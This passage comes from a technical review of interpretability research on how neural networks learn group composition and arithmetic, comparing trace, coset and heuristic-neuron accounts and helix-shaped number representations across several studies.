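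The output scores could not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict much the same scores. Suppose a network only counts the objects that ab and a candidate c send to the same place. In the example, the right answer agrees with ab on all three objects, each swap agrees on one, and the other two candidates agree on none. Subtracting 1 from these counts gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces in the table. The same relation holds for the standard representation of any number of objects, so a network could produce scores that look like traces without multiplying matrices.

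### An attempt to unify and verify

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had described part of the same structure. The triangle's matrices also permute its three corners, and the standard matrices for five objects permute five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. They also found that neurons are built around pairs of vectors from such a set, and that a neuron's input from a or b measures the matrix along one vector of its pair.

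This explains both earlier findings. The measurement is a combination of entries from one matrix, as the trace account requires. It is also constant on cosets, because several permutations send a given corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when it has both properties. They could also explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the standard representation and ten for the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

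Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the explanation into a proof of accuracy. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation as input.

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

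The real network must be right on all of those inputs. This guarantee is true even if the explanation is bad, though it will be weaker. A good explanation also saves computation. Under this one, the idealised network's scores depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a single run covers all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. For 45 per cent of them, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, and on average it took about a third as long as testing every pair. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, although those networks were almost perfectly accurate. Many of these departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. A version of the program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of the coset account into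 a program may have been too pessimistic.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This is troubling because interventions are supposed to distinguish a real mechanism from a merely plausible one. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that it rules out alternatives, and these evidently did not rule out enough.

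### What the disagreement means

Most of the measurements were undisputed. Stander and colleagues saw the same concentration on particular group representations, and all the networks Wu and colleagues examined also showed concentration on cosets. The researchers disagreed about the operation connecting these facts, particularly whether the neurons multiply matrices.

All three accounts are short and use standard group theory, which supports fairly well the claim that toy networks learn compact algorithms. The claim that analysts can recognise such algorithms looks weaker. All three teams knew the relevant mathematics and could run every input, yet Wu and colleagues consider the first two teams' explanations incomplete and claim to understand only about half of their own networks.

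The problem probably extends beyond groups. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations fitted one circuit, and several algorithms matched the same network under causal tests. Some pairs of explanations that agree about every intervention may be the same explanation in different words, but the trace and coset accounts led their proponents to expect different things.

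Even so, what networks learn on these tasks is predictable. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer network trained on the full table of any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible group representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs and an idealised form of training. The paper fully explains how the neurons combine to produce the right answer only for groups where the order of combining elements doesn't matter.

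Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, made predictions about individual training runs. They used the multiplication table for permutations of five objects to compute a 16-dimensional subspace, out of 120 dimensions, in which the network's vectors for the permutations should end up. Ordinary networks memorised their training pairs within 390 steps but took a median of 64,050 to generalise. Confining the vectors to the predicted subspace reduced the median to 150. When they allowed only group representations that do not distinguish all the permutations, accuracy stalled at a ceiling they had calculated beforehand. For example, a network using only the sign can narrow the answer to 60 permutations, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 in 60.

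Networks trained without intervention moved towards the same subspace. By the end of training, a median of about 90 per cent of the vectors' squared length lay inside it, against 13 per cent by chance. Eight of the 20 runs stopped well short of this but still generalised. This is about as strong as evidence for the hopeful argument gets, because the researchers predicted the subspace before training began. But they could predict it only because each permutation entered the network as its own label. Jeong and colleagues report that their predicted subspace is no better than a random one when the network sits behind an ordinary encoder, and that it is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure. A language model trained on textbook passages about permutations is presumably much closer to those cases.

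### Looking for the concepts themselves

A network could compose permutations perfectly without having any notion of a subgroup or an identity element. Kvinge and colleagues looked for such notions directly. They trained transformers and plain multilayer networks on 15 groups:

- addition modulo 64, 67, 100, 256, 257, 508 and 512
- the permutations of four, five and six objects
- the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 30, 50, 60, 120 and 240 sides

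They looked for signs of a concept in how accuracy changed during training, in how the networks handled elements absent from the training data, and in the activations.

For commutativity, the property that ab = ba, they used only modular addition, since order matters in the other groups. They measured how often a network gave the same answer to a + b and b + a, whether or not the answer was right. Any perfectly accurate network, even a lookup table, would score 100 per cent, so they compared this rate with how often the network gave the same answer to unrelated sums of equal value, such as 3 + 9 and 5 + 7. During training, agreement fell less and recovered faster for reversed sums than for unrelated ones. Reversed sums also produced more similar activations.

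Kvinge and colleagues then removed every sum containing a particular number from the training data and tested the network on those sums. It gave the same answer for both orders of a pair more often than independent random guesses would, but this agreement fell early and never recovered. A network that favoured a few answers for unfamiliar inputs would also match more often than random guesses. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a transformer uses the same vector for a number in either position, apart from an adjustment for position, so some of the symmetry comes from the architecture. They consider each result weak evidence on its own and conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

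The search found no evidence that the networks had learned the concept of an identity element. If a network had learned at some point that adding zero changes nothing, its accuracy on sums containing zero should have risen above its overall accuracy, but the two rose together. Nor could any network reliably combine the identity with an element left out of training. This second test is very demanding, because training gives the network no link between the unseen element as an input and the same element as an answer. A special rule for the identity would also help little during training, since only 199 of the 10,000 sums in addition modulo 100 contain a zero.

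Subgroups gave the best results. Kvinge and colleagues trained probes to tell whether both elements of a pair belonged to a given subgroup, and compared them with probes for random subsets of the same size. The subgroups included the even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce), the rotations of a polygon, and the multiples of 2 and of 5 in addition modulo 100. The subgroup probes were generally much more accurate, especially in later layers. This comparison matters a great deal in the plain networks, because their input lists the two elements and a probe can read membership directly from it.

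But the probes' accuracy varied from run to run, and they barely beat chance in some networks that had mastered the group operation. They found no trace of the even permutations in transformers that learned the permutations of five objects within 20 to 50 epochs, but did find one in transformers that took more than 100. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the slower runs reach cleaner solutions, which contain more of the algebraic structure.

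The circuits described earlier could explain the probes' success even if no network has a concept of a subgroup. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had neurons for the sign, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones. Similarly, in addition modulo 100, a wave of frequency 50 puts all the even numbers at one point on the circle and the odd numbers at the opposite point. A probe could easily find the subgroup of even numbers in a network that happened to use this wave, but perhaps not in one that used other frequencies. This would also account for the variation between runs, though Kvinge and colleagues did not test it.

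### When symbols have no fixed meaning

In all of these experiments, each symbol stands for the same element throughout training, so a network can store what it learns about that element in the symbol's vector. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed this option by reassigning the symbols at random for every sequence. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 equations from small groups. The letter p might be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next, and the network could infer its meaning only from the other equations in the sequence.

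The transformer learned to do this almost perfectly, including for groups of eight elements that were not in its training data. Todd and colleagues proposed five strategies that could produce the answers and, for each strategy, built test sequences it could solve. The results below are for sequences of 50 equations.

| Strategy | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeats the answer to an identical earlier question | 100% |
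| Commutative copying | Answers ab with an earlier answer to ba | 98% |
| Identity recognition | Answers with the other symbol if one is the identity | 99% |
| Cancellation | Rules out answers until one remains | 97% |
| Associativity | Chains earlier equations together | 60% |

Cancellation works because, in a group, combining u with different elements always gives different results. In a group with only the elements u, v and w, if uu = v and uv = w, then uw must be u, because the other two answers are taken. Todd and colleagues found one subspace of the activations that tracked which symbols belonged to the same group and another that tracked which answers were no longer possible. Copying the contents of either subspace from one sequence to another changed the model's answer as this account predicts.

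The network did have a mechanism for the identity. One attention head raised the scores of both symbols in the question. Another found earlier equations that showed which symbol was the identity, then lowered that symbol's score, leaving the other symbol as the answer. For example, if the sequence contains dc = c, then d is the identity and the answer to dp must be p. The activations for questions involving the identity also formed their own cluster, regardless of the symbols or group.

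Todd and colleagues tested this by steering the network's activations. When they pushed the activations for an ordinary question towards the identity cluster, the network gave both symbols in the question nearly equal scores. When they also inserted a false equation implying that one of those symbols was the identity, the network scored the other symbol higher. Pushing the activations away from the cluster had the opposite effect, and corrected the network's answers to ordinary questions when a false equation had made them wrong.

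### Using a structure and holding the concept

The contrasting results on the identity show that a network can use a mathematical structure to compute correctly without representing the corresponding concept. A network uses a structure if its method works because the task has that structure. It represents the concept only if it also has an internal state that stands for the property in different cases and affects what the network does next.

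The modular adder places zero, the identity for addition, at an angle of zero, so adding zero doesn't rotate the other number. The network therefore doesn't need to mark zero as special. Similarly, in any group representation, multiplying a matrix by the identity's matrix leaves it unchanged. If Kvinge and colleagues' networks work this way, there may have been no separate concept of the identity for their tests to find, even though the networks handled the identity perfectly.

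Todd and colleagues' network comes closer to having the concept of an identity element. Its internal state for identity questions is the same across different symbols and groups, and changing that state changes the answers. The concept is still limited, though, since mathematicians also use the identity to define inverses, for example, and none of the five strategies does that.

Commutative copying produces outputs that look like evidence of a concept. The attention head responsible finds an earlier equation for ba and promotes its answer as the answer to ab. It does the same in groups where order matters, even when that answer is wrong. A network with a working concept of commutativity would take into account whether the group was commutative before copying the answer.

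The sign neurons are harder to classify. They respond to a real property of permutations, and the network relies on them for its answers. But they apply to only one subgroup of one group, and there is no evidence that they have anything in common with whatever separates odd and even numbers in a network trained on addition. It seems reasonable to say that the network represents whether a permutation is even, but not that it represents the idea of a subgroup.

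Whether a network learns geometric solutions or rules for handling symbols appears to depend heavily on its training task. Networks trained on symbols with fixed meanings learned geometric solutions made of waves and matrices. When the symbols changed meaning, a network trained on the same kind of algebra learned symbolic rules, which Todd and colleagues did not need waves to explain. Mathematical writing contains both kinds of symbols, since a letter such as G can mean something new in every paper while a word such as "compact" largely keeps its meaning.

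## Heuristic bundles in pretrained language models

According to the best-known account, pretrained models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, many simple rules that each raise the scores of answers fitting one pattern. In this account, the model has no overall algorithm that puts the rules in order, and it doesn't use a memorised table of answers.

We can distinguish a bundle of heuristics from memorisation or an algorithm by removing part of the mechanism. A model that had memorised its sums would have a separate entry for each one, so deleting the entry for 226 − 68 would not affect 226 − 69. The steps of an algorithm depend on one another, so removing one could spoil every answer. Deleting a heuristic should weaken the answers to all the problems that fit its pattern, without affecting the others.

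The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A rule that fits only one pair of numbers is a memorised fact. A set of rules amounts to an algorithm when a single formula generates all of them and explains why their combined outputs give the right answer, as in the modular adder.

### Finding the arithmetic circuit

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four pretrained models with no extra training on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. Each prompt had two numbers and one of the four basic operators, as in "226 − 68 =", and the model had to give the whole answer as its next token. This is possible because the models have a single token for every whole number up to about 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for the other two.

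The main analysis uses Llama3-8B and only problems that it answered correctly. The team patched one attention head or one layer of neurons at a time. For example, they ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced that component's activations with those from "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if the swap made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely.

In the resulting circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the later layers produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. When the team replaced every component outside the circuit with its average activation over all the arithmetic prompts, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96.

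Probes could decode the answer reliably only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the search for individual neurons covered the last 16 layers. Patching neurons one at a time showed that, for each operator, about 200 per layer (1.5 per cent), or about 3,200 in total, were enough for high faithfulness.

Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons are unique to each operator, so they treat the four operators as having separate circuits at this level. This figure may overstate the separation. In their appendix, they report an average overlap of 54 per cent between two operators, measured as shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either set. Since each set has 3,200 neurons, that overlap means about 2,240 shared neurons, or 70 per cent of each set.

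### Rules inside single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the important neurons' activations across pairs of numbers and converted their outgoing weights, which determine what each neuron adds to the running total, into scores for number tokens. Many of the neurons had patterns that a person could recognise and name. The team sorted these into five types:

- ranges, such as results between 150 and 180
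- remainders, such as a first number that is even
- digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place
- equal numbers, which in subtraction lead a neuron to promote 0
- small sets of unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7, which apply only to division

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. If a rule covered 500 problems, the program took the 500 problems on which the neuron had the strongest effect and checked whether the rule covered at least 60 per cent of them. By this test, 91 per cent of the top neurons followed some rule. The test is lenient, because a neuron can miss up to 40 per cent of a rule's cases and still count, and because the program tried many rules. The result therefore shows only that most of these neurons roughly follow a simple pattern.

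The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on this problem and favours results from 150 to 180. That rule comes from the paper. Two more rules, made up for illustration, favour results that end in 8 and results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. If each rule adds one point to every result it favours, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | 150 to 180 (from the paper) | Ends in 8 (invented) | Remainder 2 (invented) | Votes |
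|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 159 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules. Without the rule about the last digit, it would tie with 152, 155, 161 and several others. In the real model, the votes differ in size and many more neurons contribute, so losing one rule usually matters less.

All three rules have conditions about the result, so a neuron may have to detect that the result ends in 8 before the model has produced it. Detecting a range requires only the rough sizes of the two numbers, but detecting a last digit requires subtraction modulo 10, a small case of the problem that the toy adder solved with rotations. The classification shows when a neuron is active but not how the model computes whether the neuron's condition is met. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like number features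 contribute to the heuristics, and other researchers have found helix-shaped number codes that might supply these features. Some neurons also respond to only one of the two numbers and appear to pass information to later neurons, so the bag of heuristics is not completely unordered.

### Removing the rules

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, such as those that respond to an even first number. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the rule, and generally fell less on other problems. The team says the model still solved many of the matching problems because some neurons fail to respond to problems that their rule covers, and because several other kinds of rule support each answer.

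They also started from a single problem and switched off neurons from all the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

This pattern of damage is what we would expect if the model used heuristics, and it is evidence against a table with one entry per sum. It is weaker evidence against an orderly procedure earlier in the model. The team labelled many neurons partly by the answers they promote, and removing neurons that promote 158 should harm 226 − 68 on almost any account in which those neurons write the answer. The same problem arose with permutations, where the results of interventions seemed to support a false account of the network.

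In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to sums by Llama3-8B, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the model's errors. But those neurons provided slightly less total support for the right answer, because they responded too weakly or promoted the wrong tokens. Although the difference and the sample were both small, the result suggests that adding more rules of the same quality wouldn't make the model reliable.

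The hopeful argument relies on training to replace rough solutions with compact ones. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The final heuristics built up gradually, and those already present at each checkpoint accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the contribution from all heuristics. There was no sign that they replaced another mechanism or that another mechanism replaced them, and nothing like the cleanup in the modular adder.

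However, Pythia-6.9B never became good at arithmetic. At the end of training it got 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right, and GPT-J did about as badly, while Llama3-8B scored 97 and 96 per cent. Because Pythia-6.9B did not learn to subtract, it is a poor model for testing whether a subtraction algorithm emerges late in training. No published work appears to trace the same history in a model as capable as Llama3-8B.

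### Rules as parts of digit circuits

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, propose that the heuristics may be parts of a more organised mechanism. They looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Given 347 + 231, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512. The answer should then change from 578 to 573, taking only its last digit from the other problem's answer, 773.

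In Llama 3 8B, this kind of swap produced exactly the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units digit, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates in the 70B model were about half as high. When the swap did not change the answer, it still usually raised the probability of the intended one.

Heuristics fit this picture. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron that responds to even results among the units neurons, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. They describe this part of their work as preliminary because they inspected only the 20 highest-ranked neurons per circuit in each layer and judged them by eye.

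The account is weakest on carrying, which the main experiments avoided. When the team replaced the activations of the units neurons in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, the model shifted mostly towards 572 and much less towards 582, the answer that includes the carry. Some other mechanism must handle carries, and presumably the borrowing in 226 − 68 as well. The groups of neurons are also large, averaging about 60 per cent of a layer in Llama 3 8B. They are more organised than a loose collection of rules, but without an explanation of carrying, researchers have not recovered an algorithm for addition.

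### Symbols, words and code

An abstract concept of subtraction should apply to 226 − 68 whether it appears as an expression, a line of Python or a story about someone giving away 68 apples. If a model used unrelated heuristics for each form, it would be hard to say that the model had a single concept of subtraction. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether heuristics are shared across forms in three base models from the Llama 3 family, with roughly 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters.

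They wrote the same calculations in all three forms, so that the answer was always a single token at the end. Performance varied with the form, and on multiplication Llama-3-8B got 97 per cent right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in words. For each form and operator, they ranked neurons by their effect on 100 correctly solved problems, then kept those that appeared in all three lists. The overlap was proportionally greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the forms share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are more specific to one form.

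The model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the team preserved the 100 to 500 shared neurons in each later layer and averaged out the others. Performance fell rapidly when the team removed only the shared neurons. The team left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so these results concern the late stage of the computation.

They then took problems that the model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B and how often a shared neuron matched exactly the same families of rules in all three forms.

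| Operator | Failures repaired | Same rule families in all forms | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Over 97% | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | Over 97% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | About 90% from words, less stable from code | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one circuit for all three forms and fails when that circuit is in the wrong state. The repairs show only that the late neurons can deliver an answer in either form. Because the successful run had the same numbers and the same answer, its late neurons were already promoting the right token. The model may still calculate that answer differently in words and in code.

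The labels also give reason for caution. Exact agreement averaged 30.6 per cent, far above chance but well below what one would expect if each neuron applied one fixed rule everywhere. Partial agreement was considerably higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the rule families in any two forms. It seems that the model reuses many of the same neurons to produce numbers, and that their behaviour changes somewhat with the wording.

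*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that different forms of a problem share only the final step of writing a number. The team compared sums in text with the same sums in images, using Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. In each condition, they found 22 directions in a late layer such that swapping activations along them between two problems usually swapped the answers. Directions learned from one medium had only 53.2 per cent of the full effect when used on the same operation in the other. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the other medium raised this to 91.4 per cent.

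The team then separated the nine directions that the output layer uses to choose the next digit from the other 13, which still encoded the number. When two answers began with the same digit, swapping the contents of these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged and changed the second to match the other problem's answer in 77.6 per cent of cases. So the model had a representation of the whole result before it began writing, with the same geometry for text and images. This is better evidence for an abstract concept of number than reuse of output neurons. But it comes from near the end of the calculation, so it doesn't show whether heuristics or an algorithm produced the result.

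### Old models and one-token answers

The evidence for heuristics comes largely from models that are small and old by current standards. GPT-J dates from 2021, Pythia from 2023, and Llama 3, the best of the three, from 2024. Later studies have not changed this much. Naganna and colleagues used Llama 3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) used GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, both older than Llama 3. GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12 per cent of problems with three numbers, so results from it are weak evidence about systems that write original proofs.

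Findings can change with the model. Juan and colleagues found that wave-like directions accounted for 84 per cent of the effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B. These models are similar in size, so an account based on Llama may already be a poor guide to later models.

Evidence from commercial models is more limited. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. For addition, it described one pathway that estimates the rough size of the result and another that finds its last digit. These closely resemble a range rule and an "ends in 8" rule, though two pathways with distinct functions are more organized than a bag of heuristics.

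The evidence on Google's Gemini Pro is only indirect. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula to how accuracy changes as the numbers get longer. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, perhaps because Pro uses different procedures for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt spelled out one procedure to follow, the formula fitted all three. This explanation is plausible, but error rates alone can't show whether the procedures are algorithms or different mixtures of heuristics. No one appears to have published a neuron-by-neuron classification for a current frontier model.

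The demand for a one-token answer is a more serious limitation than age. People add large numbers by working through the digits and writing down what they carry. Nikankin and colleagues' prompts rule this out, and they acknowledge that models which split numbers into single digits might behave differently. Their experiments show what a model does in one pass without written working, and a mathematician would also use shortcuts under those conditions.

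In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) removed this restriction by letting versions of Olmo-3-7B write out their steps for sums of up to six digits. On problems that the final version finished both with and without written steps, writing them raised its accuracy by 6.2 points. Probes could decode the carries from the activations, but changing a carry rarely produced the predicted answer. On 64 test pairs in the final version, swapping a learned part of the activations produced that answer 12.5 per cent of the time, and direct patching never did. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, and knows of no study establishing that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm internally.

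The one-token results still matter when a model reasons in writing, because it produces each token in a single pass. When it reaches "226 − 68 =" halfway through a solution, predicting the next token resembles the original test. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) moves from isolated sums to 685 additions within solutions written by Gemma 2 2B. The whole system could follow an algorithm that no circuit implements, with heuristics handling the individual steps and the text keeping them in order.

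### From sums to advanced mathematics

Subtraction in one pass may be hard for a language model, although the sceptical argument treats arithmetic as the easy case. The model receives 226 as an arbitrary token and must infer from text that it is related to 225. Textbook concepts come with definitions, worked examples and theorems that connect them, so a model may get more help in learning to use them than it gets with three-digit numbers. Findings about arithmetic are therefore weaker evidence both for and against a model's ability to use abstract concepts.

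Advanced mathematics may need more than the heuristics found in Llama3-8B, because small error rates add up over a long proof. If each step were right 97 per cent of the time, like that model's additions, and errors were independent, a 50-step proof would be free of errors only about 22 per cent of the time. A system that regularly produces correct long proofs must have more accurate steps or some way of catching mistakes. Either could still involve heuristics, since better rules, written checks and repeated attempts would all raise the success rate without a compact algorithm inside the network.

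Using heuristics for sums also doesn't rule out a systematic grasp of something else. Many mathematicians rely on remembered facts and tricks for mental arithmetic and use rules of thumb in their research, but they need to be able to fall back on the definition when a rule of thumb fails. For example, a useful rule for compactness is that closed and bounded sets are compact. This is true in ordinary three-dimensional space but false in infinite-dimensional spaces, where the set of all points within distance 1 of the origin is closed and bounded but not compact.

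A model with only the simple rule would get that case wrong. A model that gets it right might be using the definition, or it might have an extra rule for a well-known textbook exception. To tell which, researchers would need to test unfamiliar cases and intervene on whatever represents the definition in the model.

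## Shared number mechanisms in pretrained language models

Several studies suggest that many heuristic neurons in pretrained models read from a shared code for numbers, rather than each working out last digits and rough sizes separately. This code appears to be built from circles much like those in the modular adder.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the sums right, respectively. To see how GPT-J encodes a single number, the researchers took a Fourier transform of its activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the activations also changed roughly linearly with the number.

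A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has one line and four circles:

a → [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A fitted matrix turns these nine numbers into an approximation of the model's activations. On the circle with period 10, 17, 27 and 37 share a point because they end in the same digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. These periods suit a decimal number system, but the researchers partly assumed this. They chose the period 100 both because its wave was strong and because people count in tens. In the toy adder, the frequencies depended on the random starting weights.

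To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the paper approximates the activations for the first number, a, in one sum with the helix, then patches this approximation into a sum with a different first number. It measures how much the score of the original sum's answer rises. The table compares this with patching in the actual activations, and with patching in an approximation built from the nine directions in which the activations vary most.

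| Task | Actual activations | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of the actual activations, compared with 37 per cent for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so having nine adjustable terms doesn't by itself explain the helix's result.

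The helix did worse than the nine main directions on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the most revealing case because its answer is *a*, so the model has nothing to calculate. Even there, the helix had only 68 per cent of the full effect, so the activations must contain something about a number that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm, the rotation procedure from the toy adder, and that GPT-J does this in four steps.

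1. The model encodes a and b as helices, each at its own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final position.
3. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b.
4. Neurons in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The best evidence is a helix for a + b that appears at the final position and affects the answer. At some layers, its nine terms preserved more of the information needed for the answer than an approximation with 27 directions did. The researchers suspect that neurons combine the inputs using the trigonometric identities that the Clock requires, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this step in the model. The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circles and computes the same answers differently, so finding helices for the inputs and the sum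 doesn't establish how the model combines the inputs. The helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

The neurons connect this account with the heuristics. GPT-J could solve 80 per cent of the prompts with about 1 per cent of its neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark described each neuron's input as a combination of lines and waves in a, b and a + b, and these descriptions gave about three quarters of the performance of the real inputs. A neuron that receives a wave of period 10 in a + b and passes on only the peaks will favour results with one particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues catalogued this kind of rule in GPT-J and other models, so the two teams may often have been describing the same neurons.

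### One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

Language models also encode the months and the days of the week in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate August halfway round a circle of 12, as one might expect from the toy adder.

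The researchers compared questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times with plain sums. They mainly used distributed alignment search, which learns a small subspace of the activations meant to represent one variable, such as the starting month. If the subspace is right, copying its contents from one question to another changes only the starting month. In the three calendar and clock tasks, this worked in 93 to 99 per cent of test cases for both the starting point and the number to add. These swaps were made at the final position, just before the neurons of layer 18. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the researchers could swap the answer instead. The layer 18 neurons therefore seem to combine the two inputs. Probes found no reliable circle of months or weekdays at that position until layers 22 to 25, after the model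 had combined the inputs.

The researchers then copied the contents of the answer subspace from one task to another. When they copied them from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. At layer 18 these transfers succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time on all three tasks, and on months about as often as the model ordinarily answers correctly. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers from months gave one of these two predicted numbers more than 60 per cent of the time. Questions whose answer was March gave different numbers depending on whether the underlying sum was 3 or 15, although a circle of 12 would put both sums at the same point.

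Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, write strongly into the answer subspace for plain addition. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds the two numbers on its own circle. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work was done, uses 6 + 8 as an example in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The sum has a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. The numbers with those remainders are 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the circles with longer periods narrow the choice to 14.

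The smaller circles, which track remainders modulo 2 and 5, help separate close neighbours such as 14 and 15, even though the remainder modulo 10 already determines those smaller remainders. The extra frequencies in the toy adder helped in the same way. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

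The next table gives accuracy with all 28 neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in layer 18 switched off instead. The questions about months, weekdays and hours go forward by at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
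| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes, but both tests left the rest of the model intact. This may be why 28 neurons are enough here, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 spread over 16 layers of a closely related Llama model. The 28 could form the sum, and later neurons could turn it into a word or number, as in the last two steps proposed for GPT-J.

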